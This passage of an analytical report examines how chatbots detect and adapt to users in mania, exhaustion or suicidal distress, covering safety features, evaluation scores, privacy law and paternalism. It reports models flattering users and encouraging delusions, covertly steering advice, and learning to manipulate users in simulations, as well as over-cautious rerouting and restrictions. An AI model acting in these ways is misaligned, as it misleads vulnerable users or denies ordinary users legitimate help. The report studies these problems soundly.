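Anthropic also switches models, but to prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. It sends some questions for its Fable models to Opus 5, and acknowledges that this sometimes reroutes harmless requests.

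### Alerting a trusted contact

ChatGPT's most intrusive measure for adults in distress works only if they set it up beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat itself.

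Trusted Contact doesn't cover mania or delusions. The London man's partner would have received no message about his week of grandiose conversations, unless he had also written about harming himself. Extending the feature to mania would let users choose while well to have someone alerted, much as some people with bipolar disorder write instructions for their families. But reviewers would have to judge from a chat whether someone was manic, which is harder than recognising a statement about suicide.

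For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tested how easy it was to find the feature, called Trusted Contact. Chatterjee, an editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during set-up. When Lim asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted.

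This was an informal test with a handful of people. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company also said adoption was good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

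Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People in her focus groups had wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often feel they are a burden, which could stop them from naming anyone.

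### Why suicide measures are further ahead

Both companies have detectors, helplines and procedures specifically for suicide. Anthropic has a formal protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Software on its website looks for such conversations and shows those users a banner with helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. One of Anthropic's system cards divides its mental health tests into two categories, one for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating. Anthropic also tests separately for encouragement of delusions.

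OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes temporary notes called safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many unsafe replies remained.

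Similar notes might be even more useful for mania, which often shows as a change over several days. If a user says on Monday that they haven't slept, the remark means more when they write on Thursday that they still haven't slept and have a plan to save Europe. But OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and mentions only biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions.

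There are practical reasons to address suicide risk first. A user may state the danger outright, and many countries have helplines. Someone who feels wonderful after three sleepless nights is unlikely to call a helpline. Raised persuadability is even harder to address, because it has no agreed signs and often calls only for a more careful answer.

Google comes closer to naming persuasion itself as a risk. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The policy covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It focuses on how persuasive the model is and doesn't adjust for whether a user is exhausted.

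### How well the chatbots score

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after an October 2025 update, the share of acceptable replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93% on the company's own test. The share rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 87% to 93% for suicidal intent.

Part of the jump probably comes from OpenAI building the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each give bad replies to a tenth of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers kept only the prompts that the older model failed, it would score zero and the newer one about 90%, although they were equally good. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump looks like overfitting, meaning that OpenAI trained the model too closely on the kind of case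 in the test.

Clinicians compared replies to difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On the automated test, bad replies fell by about 90% from the August version, even though OpenAI had already described that version as better than GPT-4o. The two sets of conversations may have differed, but a gap this wide is a reason to prefer the clinicians' lower figure. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, however. OpenAI estimated that the update cut undesirable replies in real conversations by 65%.

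OpenAI later moved to tests in which a simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, which avoids the main weakness of fixed scripts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of the chatbot's messages that complied with its policies:

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
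| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The fall in the self-harm score between June and August was statistically significant, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. The mental health scores are high, but they are calculated per message. At a score of 98.1%, a conversation with 50 replies would contain about one violation on average, and one reply that confirms a delusion could matter a great deal. OpenAI designed these simulated users to be difficult, so violations should be rarer in ordinary use.

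Anthropic's tests show that it is harder for a model to correct course in a sycophantic conversation than to avoid sycophancy from the start. Anthropic reported that in simulated conversations conducted by another Claude model, its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. It then gave the models real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic, and had them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

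When Anthropic used the same method with conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic hadn't confirmed that the older Claude had behaved badly in the sycophancy conversations, some of which may have needed little correction. Still, the low figures are worrying for a user who has spent a week developing a theory with a chatbot's encouragement. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

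In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did about as well as its predecessor on user wellbeing. In September, it reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on a set of safety tests that included wellbeing, and found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

The outside tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 with deluded users also point to an improvement, though *DelusionEval* suggests that it is incomplete.

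All these tests score only what the chatbot writes, so they don't show whether real users then slept, called a friend, postponed a decision or switched to a more agreeable chatbot. Companies could study some of these outcomes without asking about anyone's health. For example, OpenAI could randomly vary the wording of its break reminders and measure how many people stop chatting for the night.

### Complaints, and what the companies changed

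Some users object to these measures. In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was switching them to another model without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked. The next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and promised to relax the restrictions.

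The complaints returned when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. Some of them felt its replacement, GPT-5.2, didn't understand them in the same way, partly because of new guardrails that screened for possible health concerns and discouraged close relationships with the chatbot.

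Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which probably explains why that model was the best at correcting sycophantic conversations. But testers found the pushback could feel excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5. Anthropic believes this is why Opus 4.5 corrected fewer conversations, and describes the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

A company can't tell from complaints alone whether its assistant is too quick to treat users as unwell. A novelist whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as unwell has good reason to be annoyed, but a manic user may be just as annoyed by an accurate warning. To distinguish the two, the company could ask users about the warning again several weeks later, when most episodes of sleeplessness or intoxication would be over.

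## What detection costs in privacy

A company would have to keep a record of which users it had warned if it wanted to ask them about the warning several weeks later. The record would name people whom software had flagged as possibly manic, psychotic or intoxicated, many of whom had never mentioned their health. If the state was rare, most of them would have been flagged wrongly.

### Information the user never gave

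Software that infers a user's mental state can create health information that nobody held before. Suppose a founder asks for help with a business plan at 3 a.m., and the software classifies the founder as probably manic based on the hour, the pace of the messages and the scale of the plan. The founder only asked about business. By contrast, a woman who writes "I have bipolar disorder and I've stopped sleeping" chooses what to reveal, and she can guess why the reply mentions rest.

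The founder may never learn of the label, and can't dispute it without knowing about it. Keeping quiet about health wouldn't have prevented the label, because the clues came from messages the founder had other reasons to send. What would count as a correction is also unclear. "Probably manic" can be an accurate record of the software's estimate even if the founder was well, so a company could argue there is nothing to correct.

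### Where the label "probably manic" can go

The label does the least harm if the assistant uses it for one reply and then discards it. Even then, a wrong label can make the reply worse. The founder might get a wary answer about a sound plan and mistake the wariness for a judgment of the plan.

If the assistant keeps the label in its memory, the label stays there until it is deleted, even though the episode ends after days or weeks. A remark from January could therefore still affect an answer about investments in June. OpenAI's safety summaries are temporary, which limits this problem.

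Logging the label for later review creates copies that engineers, contractors or thieves might read. Human reviewers who check a flag usually need to see the conversation too, which may mention an affair, a trade secret or somebody else's illness. But they can also overturn a false flag before it causes more harm.

An alert to a relative or friend can't be taken back. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact message leaves out the chat, but the recipient still learns that something is wrong. If the user is manic, the recipient might also have interests that conflict with the user's. A spouse could cite the alert in a custody dispute, and a business partner could use it to push the user out of the company.

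Courts can order a company to hand over data it keeps, and sometimes to preserve data it meant to delete. In May 2025, during The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations even if users had deleted them, and the requirement lasted until September. That lawsuit wasn't about anyone's health, but a lawyer in a custody or contract dispute might ask for a label describing a user's state. Insurers could want these labels too. American health insurers generally can't charge people more because of a past illness, but life and disability insurers often can.

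An employer that supplies the assistant may already have the logs. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a nurse who has told an employer's AI platform about poor sleep, burnout and money worries after a divorce. The short-staffed hospital then offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. The system already has the information it needs to pick the argument most likely to persuade the nurse. Because the nurse disclosed everything voluntarily, the harm in this example comes from reusing the information, and a rule that only banned inferring users' states wouldn't prevent it.

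### The same signal can help to sell

An assistant that can detect when a user needs a more careful answer can also detect when a sales pitch or political message is most likely to succeed. The experiments on sleep-deprived students and misleading advertisements give some reason to expect this.

A detector that is too inaccurate for safety work can still be accurate enough for selling. Suppose an advertisement for a get-rich course persuades 1% of ordinary users and 5% of manic ones. Among users flagged by the hypothetical detector whose flags for a rare state were right 6% of the time, it would persuade about 1.24%, nearly a quarter more than among users in general. The advertiser loses almost nothing on the wrong flags, whereas a company that sent every flagged user a warning about mania would upset many of them.

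The best-known precedent is a leaked 23-page Facebook document from 2017. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, it described how algorithms could work out from posts and contacts when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "stressed" or "useless", and how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis was anonymous, aggregated research that nobody had ever used to target ads, but admitted that the work had bypassed its usual review.

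The former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams later testified about the same practice. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*). The document is good evidence that somebody at Facebook thought such inferences would interest advertisers, but it doesn't show that anyone bought ads on that basis or that the ads would have worked better.

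A firmer precedent involves information that people had disclosed. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million. The commission charged that BetterHelp had promised to keep customers' health information private, then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in 2026. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that the first ads went to signed-in adults in the United States on the free plan or the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that advertisers can't see chats, memories or personal details and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

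OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, rule out ads in conversations that show unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental health distress, or personal vulnerability such as grief, loneliness or "serious instability". OpenAI also refuses political ads and ads for psychedelics.

The listed examples don't mention exhaustion or mania. "Serious instability" could cover mania, but the founder's cheerful messages about a new company show no distress, and a passing remark about not sleeping doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation from ads. OpenAI may also approve American advertisers of personal loans and investing services, which are risky to show someone who feels they can't fail. The rule also applies to conversations rather than people, so a man could describe his sleepless week in one chat and see an ad in the next, when he asks about flights.

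Withholding information from the advertiser doesn't remove the danger either, because OpenAI's own software decides where ads appear. If a system learned to maximise clicks, it might start targeting tired or elated users without anyone intending it, much as models in simulations learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation. OpenAI has not reported any such effect. Removing detection entirely would also remove the policy's protection, because software can't keep ads out of vulnerable conversations without first judging which ones are vulnerable.

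### Health data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Using data counts as processing, so the law can cover even a label that lasts for a single reply.

Inferences can count as health data. In *Case C‑21/23* (2024), the EU's highest court ruled on a pharmacist who sold medicines through an online platform. *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that the order data were health data because they could link a product and its medical use to an identifiable person. The court required only a degree of probability, rather than certainty, that the medicine was for the customer. In a 2023 case about Meta, the same court had held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or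 not the information is correct.

By that reasoning, the label "probably manic" is very likely health data even when it is wrong. A record of weeks of insomnia would almost certainly qualify too, but a guess that someone slept badly one night is more doubtful.

The United Kingdom takes a narrower view. According to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, the British test depends on whether an organisation intends to make such an inference or to treat people differently because of it, whereas the EU court considers intention irrelevant. A mania detector would meet the British test too, because its purpose is to make the inference. The difference matters more for an ordinary assistant that only holds messages from which somebody could guess a user's condition.

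Explicit consent is the obvious legal basis for a detector in the EU, but a user in the middle of a manic episode is badly placed to give it. The GDPR also allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most manic people using a chatbot are capable. A company would therefore do best to ask for consent while the user is well. Users can also request the data a company holds about them, which should include any label the detector has given them.

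These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a position on reforming the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the reform remained a proposal.

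### Whether the AI Act protects an exhausted person

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if this materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The list doesn't include exhaustion, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that the ban doesn't protect groups outside the three categories.

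The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, and the same argument would exclude exhaustion after a sleepless night. The short duration of exhaustion is a lesser obstacle, since the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count. Exhaustion doesn't qualify as a disability either, because the Commission defines disability by long-term impairments. Oddly, this means someone with long-standing bipolar disorder could plausibly claim protection during a manic episode, while someone with the same symptoms in a first episode would have a weaker claim.

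A separate ban covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is. The Commission writes that these techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence", a description that fits exhaustion. It says exploiting loneliness may also fall under this ban. The ban covers manipulation the company did not intend, and the Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

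This second ban still has a high threshold. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that used false urgency to get a man who had been awake for two nights to hand over his savings would probably break it, but one that used the same technique to sell him an overpriced pillow probably would not. The Act is narrower than the philosophical tradition El-Sayed and colleagues draw on, in which manipulation wrongs a person even if the outcome is harmless, because it fails to respect their autonomy.

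Detection could also increase a company's legal exposure. The Commission does not hold a provider responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee, such as unknown troubles in a user's personal life. A company whose software had flagged a user as manic would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. That gives the company a good reason to act on the flag, but also an incentive to avoid detecting such states at all.

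The Act's third relevant ban is on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety uses. It covers only inferences from biometric data, which include voice and typing rhythm but not the content of messages.

| Inference | At work or in education | In a consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, from voice or typing rhythm | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, but high-risk |
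| Anxiety, from the words of a message | Outside this ban | Outside this ban |
| Fatigue, from any signal | Outside this ban | Outside this ban |

The ban doesn't cover fatigue because the Act treats it as a physical state rather than an emotion. An employer's chatbot could therefore infer the nurse's burnout from written messages without breaking the ban, though the GDPR would still apply. Whether the ban covers mania is less clear. The Commission writes that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but it also describes a system for detecting depression at work as prohibited.

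Shops have more freedom than employers to infer people's emotions. The Commission confirms that the emotion ban doesn't cover a business that infers customers' emotions from their typing or voice messages in order to personalise advertising, though the bans on manipulation and exploitation might cover it.

The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator's *Prohibited practices* notes, and each case depends on its facts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the Act prohibits practices rather than the technology itself, so the same detector may be lawful in a safety feature and unlawful in a scam. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments of July 2026, the two bans that took effect on 2 December cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not vulnerability. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk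 uses such as emotion recognition until December 2027.

### American state laws

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the companies that work for them. It usually doesn't apply to a chatbot that someone uses at home, so state laws matter more.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to addressing inferred states. Its definition of consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary for a service the consumer has requested, and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell them. People can sue over violations. A company might argue that it needs to detect mania to provide a safe assistant, but it could hardly argue that it needs to do so for advertising.

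By contrast, laws on companion chatbots require companies to look for signs that a user is in danger. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, without including any personal information. Both laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so neither requires a company to detect mania or lack of sleep.

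Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots deals most directly with exploitation. It bars suppliers from using what a user writes to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present the ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would think can provide it, so it may not cover a general-purpose assistant even if users tell it the same things.

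### Designs that reduce the cost

| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the label after each reply | Later conversations | Patterns that develop over days |
| Processing on the device | Typing, voice and sleep records | Accuracy, and outside checks on errors |
| Showing the user every flag | The chance to object | Discretion, if others see the screen |
| Opt-in | The user's choice | Most people who don't expect to need it |
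| Banning commercial use | Users' money and votes | Advertising revenue |

Discarding the label offers only limited protection if the company keeps the conversation, because anyone who later obtains the transcript can run a new, perhaps less careful, model on it and produce the label again. To prevent this, the company would have to delete the messages as well, and users would lose their chat history. A compromise would be to keep a note for about two weeks and then delete it.

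Processing on the device works best for signals that a chatbot company doesn't already receive. A phone could compare its owner's current typing with their usual typing and send the assistant only a request for short, plain answers. But the request would hint at the user's state, and the company would still receive the user's messages. Keeping the data on the phone also does little to protect it from a partner who knows the passcode.

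Visible flags are the fairest option for someone like the founder, who could reply to one that the product launches on Friday. But they could backfire with a user who is already paranoid. The American woman who was looking for her brother believed that ChatGPT was testing her, and a notice that software was assessing her mental state would have seemed to confirm it. Repeating the user's own remarks instead of naming a category would reduce that risk.

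Opt-in detection fits the law best and works well for people who know their own pattern. Someone with bipolar disorder could decide while they are well what the assistant should look for and how long it should remember it. But most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, so few would have had a reason to sign up. The London man who took psilocybin had no psychiatric history either.

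Banning commercial use of these flags would not make users less safe, provided that a company could still use a flag to withhold an ad. The ban would have to cover the company's own subscriptions and engagement targets as well as outside advertisers, since a lonely or elated user may be just as easy to sell an upgrade to. It would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside the company sees what each user is shown. Auditors could still check compliance without reading anyone's messages, by sending an assistant pairs of invented conversations that differ only in whether the user has slept and comparing the ads and offers it returns.

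## Whether protecting users in these states is unjustified paternalism

A company could wrong a user by acting on an inference about her, even if it kept every such inference private. Suppose a woman writes to an assistant at one in the morning that she took psilocybin two days ago, has barely slept since, and wants help resigning from her job tonight. Her message could be the same whether she decided to resign last winter and only now found the courage or first had the idea during the trip.

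### Mill's bridge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will do them good. Philosophers disagree about when this is acceptable, and they usually test their views on John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in time. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

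The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg is the best-known defender of soft paternalism. On this view, when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect their choice once it is voluntary. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* credits Feinberg with the best arguments against hard paternalism but holds that they fail. Even someone who accepts hard paternalism from a legislature or a doctor has reason to be wary of it from an assistant, because an assistant usually knows a user only from what she types.

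Whether protecting a user is justified also depends on whether she is wrong about facts or has unusual values. Weak paternalists would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he thinks he will float, but not if he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important. Similarly, an assistant can correct a user who believes her savings will last a year when they will last six weeks, but she isn't making an error it could correct if she has come to care less about money.

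Much of what an assistant might do is barely paternalistic. Telling the woman that her employer may not let her withdraw a resignation doesn't interfere with her choice. Refusing to write the letter is a borderline case, since she can write it herself. Secretly giving her worse help so that she gives up would be much more clearly paternalistic, because it works by deceiving her.

### Capacity for one decision at one time

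Soft paternalists need a way to tell whether a choice is voluntary. Medicine has a related but narrower idea, decision-making capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, most theorists agree that it requires four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning about them. Clinicians assess it for a particular decision at a particular time. A manic man might have the capacity to consent to a blood test but not to sell his house, and an exhausted woman might lack the capacity for a complicated decision at night but have it the next morning.

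The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, treats adults as having capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Neither an unwise decision nor a diagnosis is enough to show that someone lacks capacity. The Act covers temporary impairments, and anyone who decides for another person must consider whether and when that person is likely to regain capacity.

Judgements of capacity can differ within one illness, as they did for the London man who became manic after taking psilocybin. Shah and Morrin report that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and to decide about using a chatbot, so his care plan could bar him from ChatGPT. Some weeks later he was still hypomanic and had poor insight, but his doctors judged him capable of refusing olanzapine and stopped prescribing it.

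Many manic patients lack capacity to make decisions about treatment. *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* combines four studies of hospital patients and estimates that about 26% had capacity. One of the four didn't report whether its patients were manic or depressed when tested, and without that study the figure is 21 out of 109, or 19%. Manic people outside hospital are probably less ill, so more of them may have capacity. The studies also provide little evidence about capacity for other decisions, such as leaving a job.

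Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, point out that manic patients who lack capacity have typically lost insight and appreciation, whereas general medical patients who lack it more often have cognitive problems. A manic user could therefore write a lucid comparison of two pension schemes without grasping that the risks apply to them. An assistant that judged capacity by a message's coherence would miss this.

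Some philosophers would require a person to have more decision-making ability when a mistake would be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. The student is no less able when a place at chef school depends on the omelette, but we might want better odds. Critics reply that this confuses how able someone is with how much protection they need. Whichever side is right, the difference in risk matters for an AI assistant, because a user who holds off on sending a letter can still send it tomorrow but may be unable to take it back once it is sent.

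### Testing the case for adapting

The argument for treating users in these states differently has four premises:

1. People in these states accept claims they would otherwise reject.
2. The assistant can tell well enough who is in such a state.
3. Its adapted reply reduces the harm.
4. Being treated this way costs little when the assistant is wrong.

The experiments only partly support the claim about persuadability. Sleepless students gave more weight to a mediocre adviser, but other tired volunteers made less use of new evidence, and people under threat took in bad news better. A deeper objection is that changing your mind in such a state isn't necessarily a mistake. The woman may have realised during her trip that her job was making her miserable, and therapists give people psilocybin partly in the hope of such changes.

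A brief change of values doesn't make a choice invalid either. *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* imagines a frugal man who sees a $500 steak at the next table, orders one on impulse and regrets it when the bill comes. His desire was sudden, beyond his control and short-lived, but the restaurant didn't rob him. The best reply is that valid consent doesn't settle how others should behave. The same paper accepts that friends owe a manic person more than respect for his consent, so they may have to refuse money that he is competent to give away. An assistant that offers personal advice has taken on a role somewhat closer to a friend's than the restaurant did by selling a steak.

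The claim that the assistant can tell when a user is in such a state is weaker, since most flags for a rare state are wrong. Mistakes would also affect some users more than others. Doctors once tended to assume that everyone with a mental illness was incompetent, and an assistant that remembered a user's bipolar disorder could repeat this mistake by questioning every ambitious plan she made while well. It might also question a man taking a steady dose of methylphenidate whenever he wrote a long, enthusiastic message. Both would learn to hide their medical history, and the assistant would then know less when that history mattered.

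*AI Psychosis* acknowledges that adapting replies to an inferred delusion score would require proper consent and clear communication with users. An assistant can avoid some of these problems by responding to what users say about their present condition and ignoring old diagnoses. The woman, for example, mentioned the psilocybin and the lack of sleep herself.

No trial has shown that an adapted reply makes a rash decision less likely, and it could even do harm. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find a way round them, though it also warns that complying uncritically abandons a duty of care. By disengaging, someone who has stopped listening to her family might lose the last source she trusts. The London man had found AI reliable for years and saw it as a "trustful source". His trust made the chatbot's flattery more dangerous, but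 it also means he might have listened to honest doubts from the chatbot when he did not listen to his family and doctors. This is a reason to voice doubts while continuing to help.

It is also hard to decide how long a user should wait. One night's sleep may be enough for a tired person, but *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* cites a median length of 13 weeks for mood episodes in bipolar I disorder, the form that includes full mania. A manic user who waits until morning will probably still be manic, and asking someone to put off a decision for three months is a much larger demand.

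Whether a mistake costs little depends on what the assistant does. If we are willing to weigh costs against benefits, a response is worthwhile when enough of the flags behind it are right:

share of flags that must be right = cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + harm prevented by a right flag)

Suppose that a rash resignation does 100 points of harm, and that the responses have these invented effects:

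| Response | Cost when the flag is wrong | Average harm prevented when it is right | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting she send the letter after sleeping | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Refusing to write the letter | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Alerting a relative | 60 | 40 | 60% |

In this example, refusing prevents no more harm than suggesting a delay, because anyone can write a resignation letter in a few minutes. The hypothetical detector whose flags were right 6% of the time would barely justify suggesting a delay, and would not justify either of the other responses.

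Followers of Kant would object to the whole calculation because they believe that overriding an adult's rational choice treats her as a mere means to her own good, however much good it does. The calculation also counts each mistake separately. One unneeded question about sleep is trivial, but a woman with bipolar disorder who hears it every week may reasonably conclude that the assistant doesn't take her seriously.

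### Whether steering someone towards caution is also persuasion

If the woman is unusually easy to influence, "sleep on it" may move her as easily as "go for it" would. An assistant that takes advantage of this seems to be doing what it is supposed to protect her from.

The assistant can't completely avoid influencing her. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, argue that any way of presenting options makes some of them more likely to be chosen. Returning a polished letter without comment makes it easier for her to resign tonight. But Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to serve the goals of the person being nudged, and the assistant may not know what hers are.

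The AI system may also have leanings of its own. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions. Sharma and colleagues describe long conversations in which Claude told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. Users often accepted these judgements with replies such as "I'll do it". Advice to keep a steady job could come from the same habit.

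Therapists who use psychedelics face a similar problem. Villiger and Trachsel argue in *With Great Power Comes Great Vulnerability* that these therapists have unusual power over patients because, according to the REBUS theory, the drugs relax firmly held beliefs. In ordinary psychotherapy, beliefs change slowly and the patient can leave. In electroconvulsive therapy, the patient is unconscious, but the doctor can't choose how the patient's beliefs change. A psychedelic therapist can influence the direction of the change, a single session can be enough to produce it, and patients do badly if they fight the experience.

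Villiger and Trachsel add that beliefs may stay easier to revise after the session, when therapists help patients make sense of it. They recommend telling patients about this influence before they consent, holding preparatory sessions, starting with a lower dose and overseeing therapists more closely. They also cite Oregon's code of ethics for psilocybin, which requires facilitators to be as non-directive as possible because clients are suggestible during and after a session.

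By that standard, the assistant shouldn't tell the woman whether to leave her job or what her trip meant. It can discuss whether to wait, since a delay leaves the decision with her. But a delay isn't always neutral, because she may have an abusive manager or a job offer that expires at midnight. The assistant should ask whether anything depends on deciding tonight, and give its reasons openly so she can reconsider them after she has slept. It also shouldn't just agree with everything, because enthusiastically developing her plan would direct her too.

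### One standard of honesty for everyone

The main alternative is to make no judgement about the user. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, includes a principle that suits this approach. Under it, the model should treat users as intelligent adults, point out any risks they may not have considered, and then respect their choice. For example, everyone who asked for a resignation letter would get the letter and a short note about notice periods and savings.

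Treating all users the same way avoids the errors and records that come with detection, and it can't stigmatise people with a diagnosis. It also protects people who say nothing about their condition. Most of the worst replies in the case reports would have been wrong for any user.

The approach falls short when a reply is harmless to most people. "Congratulations, that takes courage" is a pleasant reply to a rested woman who has planned her resignation for months. The same words could strengthen a manic user's belief that he can't fail, though they contain nothing false. A user who takes in encouragement more readily than warnings may remember the congratulations and forget an accompanying note about savings. If a company removed all warmth from such replies, everyone would get a colder assistant for the sake of a small minority.

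A single standard can still produce different replies. If the rule is to mention whatever is relevant to the decision, then going two nights without sleep is relevant for anyone, and a friend would say so without diagnosing the person. This removes much of the conflict between adapting to users and treating them all alike, but the conflict remains for the cheerful manic user who mentions neither sleep nor drugs.

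### Consent given in advance

People can also decide beforehand how they want others to treat them. A self-binding directive is a document in which someone with a recurring mental illness consents, while well, to treatment they expect to refuse during an episode. Gergel and Owen describe a 48-year-old man who had been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, someone took everything from his flat, including his bed. He wanted doctors to treat him as soon as certain signs appeared, such as fast speech, grandiosity and talk about philosophical questions, even if he still seemed partly in control.

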